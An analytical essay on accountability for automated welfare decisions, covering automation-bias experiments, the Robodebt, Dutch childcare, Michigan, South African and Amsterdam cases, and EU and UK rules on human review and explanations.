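In the flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants did better when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students identifying enemies in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the automated aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who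 were held accountable. Each of the four conditions had only about 13 students.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which some automated functions failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots may also be accountable enough in their normal jobs that an experimenter's warning adds nothing.

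Caseworkers probably resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already have supervisors, appeals and audits. A memo reminding them that they remain accountable may therefore change little. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a more relevant test in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They planned to repeat their experiment with the Dutch school board and tell a random half of the participants beforehand that they would have to account for their decision. The conference abstract gives no results, so whether this works on administrative decisions remains open.

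### When relying on the tool looks bad

Accountability can also make people reject good advice. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "truck". For each image they chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They were right about 55% of the time on their own and knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

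A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and high scorers had a better chance of getting more work at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew the specialist had instructions to judge who would be most accurate at the same task, with the same AI, next time.

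Workers whose switches were visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for workers whose switches were private, and their final accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and neither were their choices about when to switch. Almog reproduced almost the same loss of accuracy by cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random.

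The workers were right to expect disapproval, at least from each other. Almog later paid some of them to rate other workers, with rewards that depended only on accuracy. They raised a worker's score by about one point for each percentage point of accuracy, but lowered it by 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching. In the paper's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

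confidence in own answer < accuracy of the AI

and a worker who expects a penalty for switching should switch only when

confidence in own answer < accuracy of the AI − penalty

If the AI's answer is 85% likely to be right and the penalty is 0.36, the confidence a worker needs to keep their own answer drops from 85% to 49%. Someone who was 60% sure of "bear" would therefore keep it, even though the AI's answer was more likely to be right. The actual change in behavior was much smaller. When the AI disagreed with them, workers switched about 56% of the time instead of 64%, so most of them probably expected a milder penalty.

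This is compatible with the flight simulation, where the researchers varied whether people had to answer for their work at all. Almog's workers all had to answer for their accuracy, and the only difference was whether the evaluator could also see how they had used the AI. In the Polish job centres, overrides drew attention, so the effect ran the other way, but there, as in Almog's study, people moved away from the choice that would be noticed.

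Sorting images is very different from deciding on benefits, and the workers had no duty to use their own judgment. Some reluctance to follow the program might be welcome in a benefits office. But if officials rejected its recommendations at random, they would help wrongly flagged claimants only by luck, and would also reject correct recommendations.

### What the caseworker is judged on

The caseworker in the housing benefit case can stop the payment at once, keep paying without checking, or spend 20 minutes reviewing the file, which in this example is enough to establish whether the claim is fraudulent. Suppose that 40% of such flags are right, close to the share in the earlier fraud example. Suppose also that auditors find 80% of the frauds that caseworkers miss, but only 20% of claimants whose payments are wrongly stopped appeal. The table shows the chance that a supervisor later faults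 the caseworker under different standards.

| What the supervisor judges | Stop at once | Keep paying at once | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the decision was right, if every error comes to light | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Whether the decision was right, if errors come to light at the rates above | 12% | 32% | 0% |
| Whether the caseworker checked the file | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Whether the decision matched the flag | 0% | 100% | 60% |
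| Whether the caseworker departed from the flag | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Caseworkers are judged by the outcome in both of the first two rows, but the safer guess for a caseworker in a hurry differs. If every error came to light, it would be safer to keep the payment going. Because missed fraud surfaces more often than wrongful stops, it is safer to stop the payment, even though stopping is more likely to be wrong. Checking also becomes less attractive, because the same 20 minutes removes a 40% risk in the first row but only a 12% risk in the second.

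Judging caseworkers on how they reached a decision gives them the strongest reason to open the file, and it protects those who checked properly and still got it wrong. But a supervisor may be able to see only that the file was open, not whether the caseworker read it carefully. Override logs have the same weakness.

Under a standard of conformity, checking is risky. A caseworker who finds payslips showing that the claim is honest must either override the flag and explain themselves, or stop a payment they now know to be correct. They can avoid that choice by not checking. The last row is an extreme version of the pressure on Almog's workers, because it rewards the caseworker for rejecting the flag without reading anything. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn more generally, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, that people who anticipate what a third party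 wants may make worse decisions.

A ten-month forecasting tournament gives some idea of how outcome and process standards compare in practice. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. The accuracy group made better forecasts than the reasoning group, but the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both made better forecasts than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

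Events eventually show whether a forecaster was right. Benefits caseworkers seldom get such feedback, which puts them in the second row of the table. Their agency could move them closer to the first row by having reviewers reinvestigate a random sample of decisions, including unappealed decisions to stop payments. The reviewers could also assess how each caseworker had handled the file, so that a caseworker who spent the 20 minutes on a careful check would get credit for it even if the decision turned out to be wrong.

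## Who answered when automated welfare decisions went wrong

An agency can reward caseworkers for checking carefully only if they see the cases. In Australia, Michigan and South Africa, welfare agencies let software decide most cases without a caseworker. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed applications that software had selected. All four governments wrongly demanded money from people who needed it or refused to pay them, and courts, inquiries and campaigners had to establish what had gone wrong. Amsterdam tried fraud-detection software on real applications and then abandoned it.

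| Case | What the program did | Check by a person | Who knew of the fault | Forum that exposed it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts from averaged income | Mostly removed | Government lawyers, from 2014 | Tribunals, Federal Court, Royal Commission | Refunds, disciplinary findings, two findings of corrupt conduct |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Scored applications for risk | Officials reviewed high scores | A lawyer at the tax authority, by 2017 | Ombudsman, press, parliament | Compensation, government resigned |
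| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | Found fraud and set penalties | None in most cases | Unclear before the first lawsuits | Courts, state auditors | Refunds, $20 million settlement |
| Distress grant, South Africa | Rejected people using bank and database records | Appeal, without new evidence | The grants agency | High Court | Court order, under appeal |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Flagged applications for investigation | Staff investigated the flags | The city, from its tests | The city's pilot, outside critics | Pilot ended |

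### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the incomes that welfare recipients declared with their tax records, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate.

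The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later established how the department expected to manage it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview. A letter told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or agreed with the tax figure, the program spread the income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight.

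A hypothetical case with simplified rules shows what goes wrong. A recipient's benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn up to $300 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above that. For the first 13 fortnights of the tax year she has no work and truthfully declares no income. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and leaves the benefit. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 and gives the whole tax year as the period.

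| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit that averaging would allow | $150 | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | $350 | None |

If *Y* is the year's income, *N* the number of fortnights it is spread over, *k* the number of fortnights on benefit, *F* the amount she may earn freely and *t* the rate at which the benefit falls, then

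false debt = *k*·*t*·(*Y*/*N* − *F*) = 13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $4,550

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $5,005. She owes nothing, because averaging has moved half her wages from months when she needed no help to months when she did. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have found no debt, but employers only had to name the financial year.

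Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed departmental data for the inquiry and found that almost none of the recipients with earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

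Recipients could stop the calculation by producing old payslips, but the department was asking about periods up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To save money, the department left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The department could therefore expect the program to average the incomes of most people who received letters.

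### What Australian officials knew

People inside the government knew about the fault. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March it had prepared a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required. The proposal didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that the way of assessing income would not change. Holmes thought it "not credible" that anybody closely involved could have believed the plan no longer depended on averaging.

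Recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose first tier rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision corrected only one person's debt, and the scheme continued unchanged. Engstrom and Ho found the same weakness in American appeals over disability benefits. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

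The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an inquiry into Robodebt in 2017. Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The inquiry therefore met every part of Bovens's definition of accountability except that the Ombudsman did not receive a truthful account. Heavy public criticism had started by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government did not stop raising debts based solely on income averaging until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

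By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement that AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts at $1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The scheme also failed to save money. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports planned savings of $4.7 billion, actual savings of $406 million and costs of $971 million.

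### Consequences for individual Australians in office

Taxpayers funded those payments. Establishing what individual officials owed took much longer, and different bodies reached different answers.

A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times in connection with robodebt, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. The taskforce could only publish its findings about officials who had already left, because the public service can discipline only the people it still employs.

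Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that it gave two reasons: the Royal Commission had already fully explored the six people's conduct, and the anti-corruption body could not impose sanctions itself. It later reversed the decision, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials from the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015.

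Neither faces prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions in its investigation are not admissible in a criminal court, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A forum that can make people talk may get a fuller account, but their answers can be unusable for punishing them.

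The other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct, as the welfare advocacy group ACOSS (2026) reported with dismay. Morrison was minister for social services when the plan went to Cabinet, and the Royal Commission had concluded that he failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the later investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigation blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

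Campbell was cleared of corruption but not of fault, because she had broken the code of conduct 12 times. Morrison's case, by contrast, resembles the pattern Bovens found among ministers, who tend to answer only for what they personally knew. The officials who omitted averaging from the Cabinet proposal also gave the minister a defence.

In *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, Neilson (2026) reports that a staff member at Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the Department of Human Services, says she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission. If staff come to expect such treatment, future inquiries will hear less from the people who saw a program's mistakes first.

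### Three separate failures in the Dutch childcare scandal

A harsh reading of the law and the conduct of officials caused much of the harm in the Dutch scandal, and either could have done so without an algorithm. An algorithm was also involved, and people often describe the scandal as a case of that algorithm ruining families because of their nationality.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. For example, a family that received €10,000 and owed a contribution of €1,000, but had receipts for only €900, would have had to repay the whole €10,000. A proportionate rule might have required them to repay €1,000, a tenth of the benefit. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the country's highest court for such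 disputes, upheld the authority's reading until October 2019.

The second failure was a machine-learning model that the authority began using in 2013 to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International described it in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model gave each application a risk score, counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who didn't learn why they had scored high. This is close to the "hollow check" that Busuioc warns about. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

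Officials also treated parents as fraudsters when no model was involved. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The national ombudsman criticised this in 2017. The same year a lawyer at the tax authority advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. Staff also refused repayment plans to parents they had labelled, often on weak evidence, as acting with intent or gross negligence.

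Nobody has established how many of the affected parents the model flagged. Removing it would have spared some families an investigation, probably including many of those with foreign nationality. But any family still investigated would have had to repay everything over one missing receipt. Under a proportionate law, a biased model would still have singled out foreign parents, but a mistake would have cost them far less.

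A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, the most serious political consequence in the five cases, but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so the money went from one public body to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

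### Fraud findings without a caseworker in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS and cut staff. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no satisfactory answer arrived in time, the program decided that the claimant had committed fraud. Until August 2015 it made most of these findings without staff review.

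Like Robodebt, the program could record income that people had never had. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that it spread a person's earnings across a quarter, so that someone who lost a job mid-quarter seemed to have worked while unemployed. The consequences were worse than in Australia because the program issued findings that people had lied. The penalty could be four times the benefit, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 might owe $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

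Lawsuits began in 2015, and state auditors criticised the agency the following year. The agency then reviewed its old cases, which produced unusually good evidence about human involvement. The program had made about 40,200 fraud findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong, which is still too many to call human oversight a success. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap.

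The agency refunded about $21 million, and the state moved the agency's director to another post in 2017. Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages, but the state argued for years that they could not sue for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. A judge approved it in 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic findings.

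### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. About eight million people now receive R370 a month. People apply online, and a program checks their names against government databases and gets the total paid into their accounts that month from their banks. It rejects anyone whose total is above R624.

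The bank check counts any deposit as income, so an applicant who looks after R700 for a sister without a bank account, or borrows R700 for a funeral, seems to have an income of R700. The database check is faulty because people stay in the records of the state's unemployment insurance fund or student aid scheme even when they are no longer active there. Applicants could appeal, but the regulations forbade them to submit new evidence, so they could not show what a deposit was for.

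On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled both checks unconstitutional. He accepted that a government paying out billions needs safeguards against fraud, and he accepted its questions about applicants' other money. But he defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work or investments, which excludes loans and gifts. The parties agreed that the databases were unreliable, and the grants agency's reports had called its bank check a "blunt instrument". Twala concluded that the government kept using the checks in order to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

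He also objected to how officials resolved conflicts between the two checks, because the regulations gave them no proper guidance and so left them with "unfettered discretion". His complaint therefore covered human decisions as well as the program, which applied a bad definition too rigidly.

In the judgment, Twala quoted an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that such litigation can "exact a detailed accounting from government". He criticised the social development department and the grants agency for failing to provide one. They did not fully answer the applicants' evidence and left the National Treasury, which doesn't run the grant, to do so.

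It is hard to say how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government also lowered the income limit that month. The applicants told the High Court that old unemployment data could be causing a false rejection rate of 35%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in the appeal court they cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of appeals by rejected applicants failed. These are the applicants' figures, not findings. If the 33% and 99% figures are roughly right, and people who appeal are at least as likely to qualify as those who don't, the appeals left most mistakes uncorrected.

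The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. According to the Daily Maverick (2026), the department had always maintained that the bank check was one of its most accurate tools. Its lawyer argued that with 15 million people on the system, replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the lawyer admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the records corrected. Judges asked why people who could not afford a phone had to apply with one.

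Three months later, on 25 November, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had still not ruled. The department is holding back a permanent replacement for the grant until the court rules. *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (IEJ, 2026), a statement by the think tank that brought the case, says the Treasury has pressed the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. The applicants won on almost every point in January 2025, but no official or minister has yet faced personal consequences from any of the proceedings.

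### A pilot that Amsterdam gave up

Amsterdam's Smart Check was supposed to find welfare applications that deserved investigation. It used details such as a person's address, assets and earlier claims to calculate a risk score, and staff investigated applications with high scores. To avoid another childcare scandal, the city chose a model that experts could interpret, left out nationality, and consulted welfare recipients, who opposed the project.

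A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that the model wrongly flagged migrants too often in early tests. The designers adjusted the training data to correct this and tried the model on live applications in 2023. It then wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too often and was no clear improvement on the caseworkers, so the city stopped the trial.

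The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a program that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. It attributes the decision to stop the program to criticism from campaigners, lawyers and researchers, and says an evaluation later confirmed the faults.

Whether the tests or outside criticism stopped the program matters because Amsterdam is the best case for the view that algorithms support accountability. If the tests stopped it, an agency learned from its own figures that a design was failing and acted before the harm spread. If outside criticism did, the case shows the value of a public forum more than the value of testing. Both probably contributed. The city had measured errors by group, which gave critics specific results to criticise, and without critics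 it might have tried a third adjustment. Either way, the harm was limited mainly because the program was still a pilot, though some people did face investigations because of it.

Consulting recipients may also have been more useful than it seemed. The Max Planck Society describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a quicker one by an AI system that wrongly rejected more applicants. Benefit recipients trusted the AI less than other people did, and the others overestimated recipients' trust in it even when paid to guess accurately. Telling people that they could appeal to a human made little difference. Officials and ministers who approve such programs seldom live on the benefits themselves, and they too may overestimate recipients' trust.

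### Bad rules and what automation added to them

In three of the four harmful cases, the central fault was a wrong way of calculating income that anyone could have understood. Australia averaged income over a year, Michigan allegedly spread it over a quarter, and South Africa counted every deposit as income. None of these methods needed machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as a rigid system of business rules. Only the Dutch risk model both learned from data and produced results without showing the reasons to the officials who reviewed them. The harshest consequences in the Dutch case came from the law.

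These scandals give little support to the claim that opaque models prevent officials from explaining their decisions. An Australian official could have explained income averaging in two sentences, but an honest explanation would have revealed that the scheme was unlawful.

Automation still mattered. In 2015 the Australian department ran a manual version of its scheme, which also relied on tax data when people failed to respond, so staff could produce false debts by hand. But a department whose staff checked 20,000 files a year could not have sent out hundreds of thousands of false debts. Automation also removed the compliance officers who used to telephone employers and might have noticed that many debts disappeared once payslips arrived. In South Africa, the government cited scale as part of its defence, saying it could no longer manage without the program.

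The faults lasted for reasons of policy and law. Australian ministers wanted savings, and the proposal that went to Cabinet concealed the legal problem. The South African government budgeted for 10.5 million recipients while accepting that more than 18 million people qualified, so a perfectly accurate program would have exceeded the budget.

### Which position each case fits

Robodebt supports the critics' argument about designers better than any experiment could. Recipients could not question the people who decided to average incomes, and the staff who dealt with the public had little left to decide. Robodebt is also consistent with Cofone and Strandburg's suspicion that agencies hide what would embarrass them. The South African case supports both points, if Twala's view of the government's motives is upheld on appeal. The Michigan case supports the argument about designers, since claimants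 could not argue their case to a person until after the program had found them guilty.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits these cases less well, because none of the main inquiries blamed front-line staff. The Australian bodies named senior officials, and the Dutch government resigned. Australia, Michigan and South Africa are weak tests of the idea, though, because their agencies had removed the caseworkers who might have taken the blame. The South African appeals process is closer to what Green fears from human oversight. The government offered appeals as the remedy for faulty checks, but under the regulations before the High Court, those deciding appeals could not consider the evidence that would have exposed the faulty checks.

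Defenders of these systems can point out that forums were able to examine them thoroughly once they tried. Michigan could review about 62,800 findings and count the wrong ones. One court ruling could reject averaging for everyone because the same formula had produced every debt. If thousands of caseworkers had each misjudged income in their own way, no single ruling could have corrected them all. Amsterdam, the only one of the five to act on a test before full use, shows that an agency can do some of this examination itself.

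But an automated program does not force an agency to check its results. The Australian department launched its online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the earlier trials, although the 40% response rate was already in its files. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar at an organisation that joined the South African appeal as a friend of the court, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments relying on them have to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

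These five cases are a poor guide to how often that happens. Four are famous because they went badly wrong, and Amsterdam attracted attention because the city had publicly tried hard to do well. Agencies whose programs work adequately rarely make the news. Failures that nobody notices don't make the news either, so every faulty program described here is one that some forum eventually uncovered, which biases the sample in favour of forums.

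Human decisions rarely produce scandals like these, even when they do comparable harm. The American disability judge who refused nearly every claim may have wronged many people, but one at a time and with a different written reason for each. Comparing famous software failures with the ordinary running of a benefits office makes software look worse than it may be, and even more so if the office is assumed never to make mistakes.

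## Whether duties of review, reasons and record-keeping keep officials answerable

In Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and South Africa, courts and inquiries mostly held officials to account after people had lost money. Lawmakers have tried to make officials answerable earlier by requiring them to review what a program recommends, give reasons to the person affected and keep records that outsiders can inspect. For these duties to help the woman whose housing benefit stopped, they must cover the program that flagged her, and the agency must not be able to satisfy them with paperwork alone.

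### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a decision to stop someone's housing benefit. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments can use the last exception by passing such a law.

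Under guidance that European data protection authorities published in 2018, decisions would still count as "solely" automated if a caseworker confirmed two hundred flags without opening a file. For a decision to fall outside that category, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider the relevant information. Green notes that European and British guidance also treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated.

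Frequent agreement with a program, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether staff checked the cases. A caseworker could agree less often by rejecting a few flags at random. Green adds that an agency should improve or stop using a program so unreliable that staff regularly need to override it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused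 the loan.

By the same reasoning, the flag on the woman's housing benefit could count as the decision, even though a caseworker pressed the button. The ruling concerned a private contract, and the Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". But its test is how much the score influences the outcome, so an agency can't avoid it simply by writing in its manual that staff have the final say.

Britain has taken a more permissive approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a decision that receives only a token review still counts as solely automated. However, the Act generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions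 that use sensitive data, such as health records, which benefit files often contain. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could accept a kind of review that a court would have considered a formality.

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions for reviewing high-risk systems, including those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

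| Rule | Why confirming 200 unopened flags could fail | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody considered the cases | The decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies |
| SCHUFA ruling | The outcome depended strongly on the score | Article 22 applies to producing the score |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | The agency must offer safeguards but can usually continue |
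| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewers lacked competence, authority or support | Regulators can act against the supplier or agency once the duties apply |

None of these rules requires an agency to measure how many wrong recommendations its staff catch. A program with a clear reject button, good documentation and a warning about automation bias might comply with Article 14 even if caseworkers accepted 90% of its mistakes. The Act comes closer to a test of performance for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider a second check disproportionate.

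### Duties that have not started

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and migration. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, and that starting on time would have greatly increased costs.

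If an agency starts using a program before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the agency and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The same grace period covers later copies of the same model. If one benefits office installed a fraud-detection program in November 2027 and another installed an identical copy in 2029, neither would have to meet the oversight requirements until August 2030. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

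The amendments also weakened the Act's general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. This makes it harder for an auditor to show that an agency has breached the duty, although training alone might not have made caseworkers much better at spotting errors.

Some of the programs that did the most harm might fall outside the AI Act. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Australia's income averaging was that kind of calculation. The boundary is unclear because the 2026 amendments list expert systems among the types of AI that inspectors may have to assess, and many of those also rely on written rules. A claimant harmed by a bad formula needs the same protection whether or not the program legally counts as AI.

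### What a refused claimant can find out

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the leading European ruling on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman wanted a mobile phone contract, but an automated credit check found her financially unreliable. When she asked why, the company that ran the check cited trade secrets. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result.

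The Court added that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. A company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. Eric Loomis had no such procedure for finding out how COMPAS produced the score used in his criminal case.

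Suppose the woman with the housing benefit gets an explanation like this. She learns that her neighbourhood contributed 25 of her 65 points, and that she would not have been flagged without them. That is enough for her to challenge the use of her address as discriminatory, but to find out whether the agency has any evidence of fraud, she needs the facts the caseworker relied on. If the caseworker had nothing beyond the flag, that is probably the most useful thing she could learn.

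In an opinion quoted by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, argued that people should learn both how a system calculated its output and why it reached a certain result. That would be more useful to them than a general description of the program.

The GDPR right has a gap because it applies only if the decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22. If the agency shows that a caseworker properly reviewed the flag, it may no longer owe the woman an explanation of the score, even though the flag may have influenced the caseworker.

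The AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, partly fills that gap. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, including those a person makes. The agency must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the woman, this might mean a letter saying that a program selected her claim, that a caseworker checked her tax record, and that undeclared wages in March led to the stop. She could then show the agency her March payslip.

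The article also allows a much less helpful letter, such as "An AI system assisted our staff, who decided on the basis of your circumstances." This mentions the system's role and an element of the decision, but gives her nothing to rebut. Other laws can also restrict the right, and a government might do this for fraud investigations. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so she probably could not rely on it yet.

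BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that an explanation should contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to a regulator. It wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they refuse to explain. It cites another Court of Justice ruling, which held that people need enough information to decide "whether there is any point" in going to court. That is a sensible test for a benefits letter too. A letter that describes the program accurately still fails it if the woman can't tell from the letter whether to appeal.

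A Spanish case led to an order to release source code, rather than to a personal explanation. The code is for BOSCO, government software that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked for it in 2018 after finding that BOSCO had turned down some people who seemed eligible. The government objected on grounds of intellectual property and security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release, reasoning that the public has an interest in examining programs that determine people's rights.

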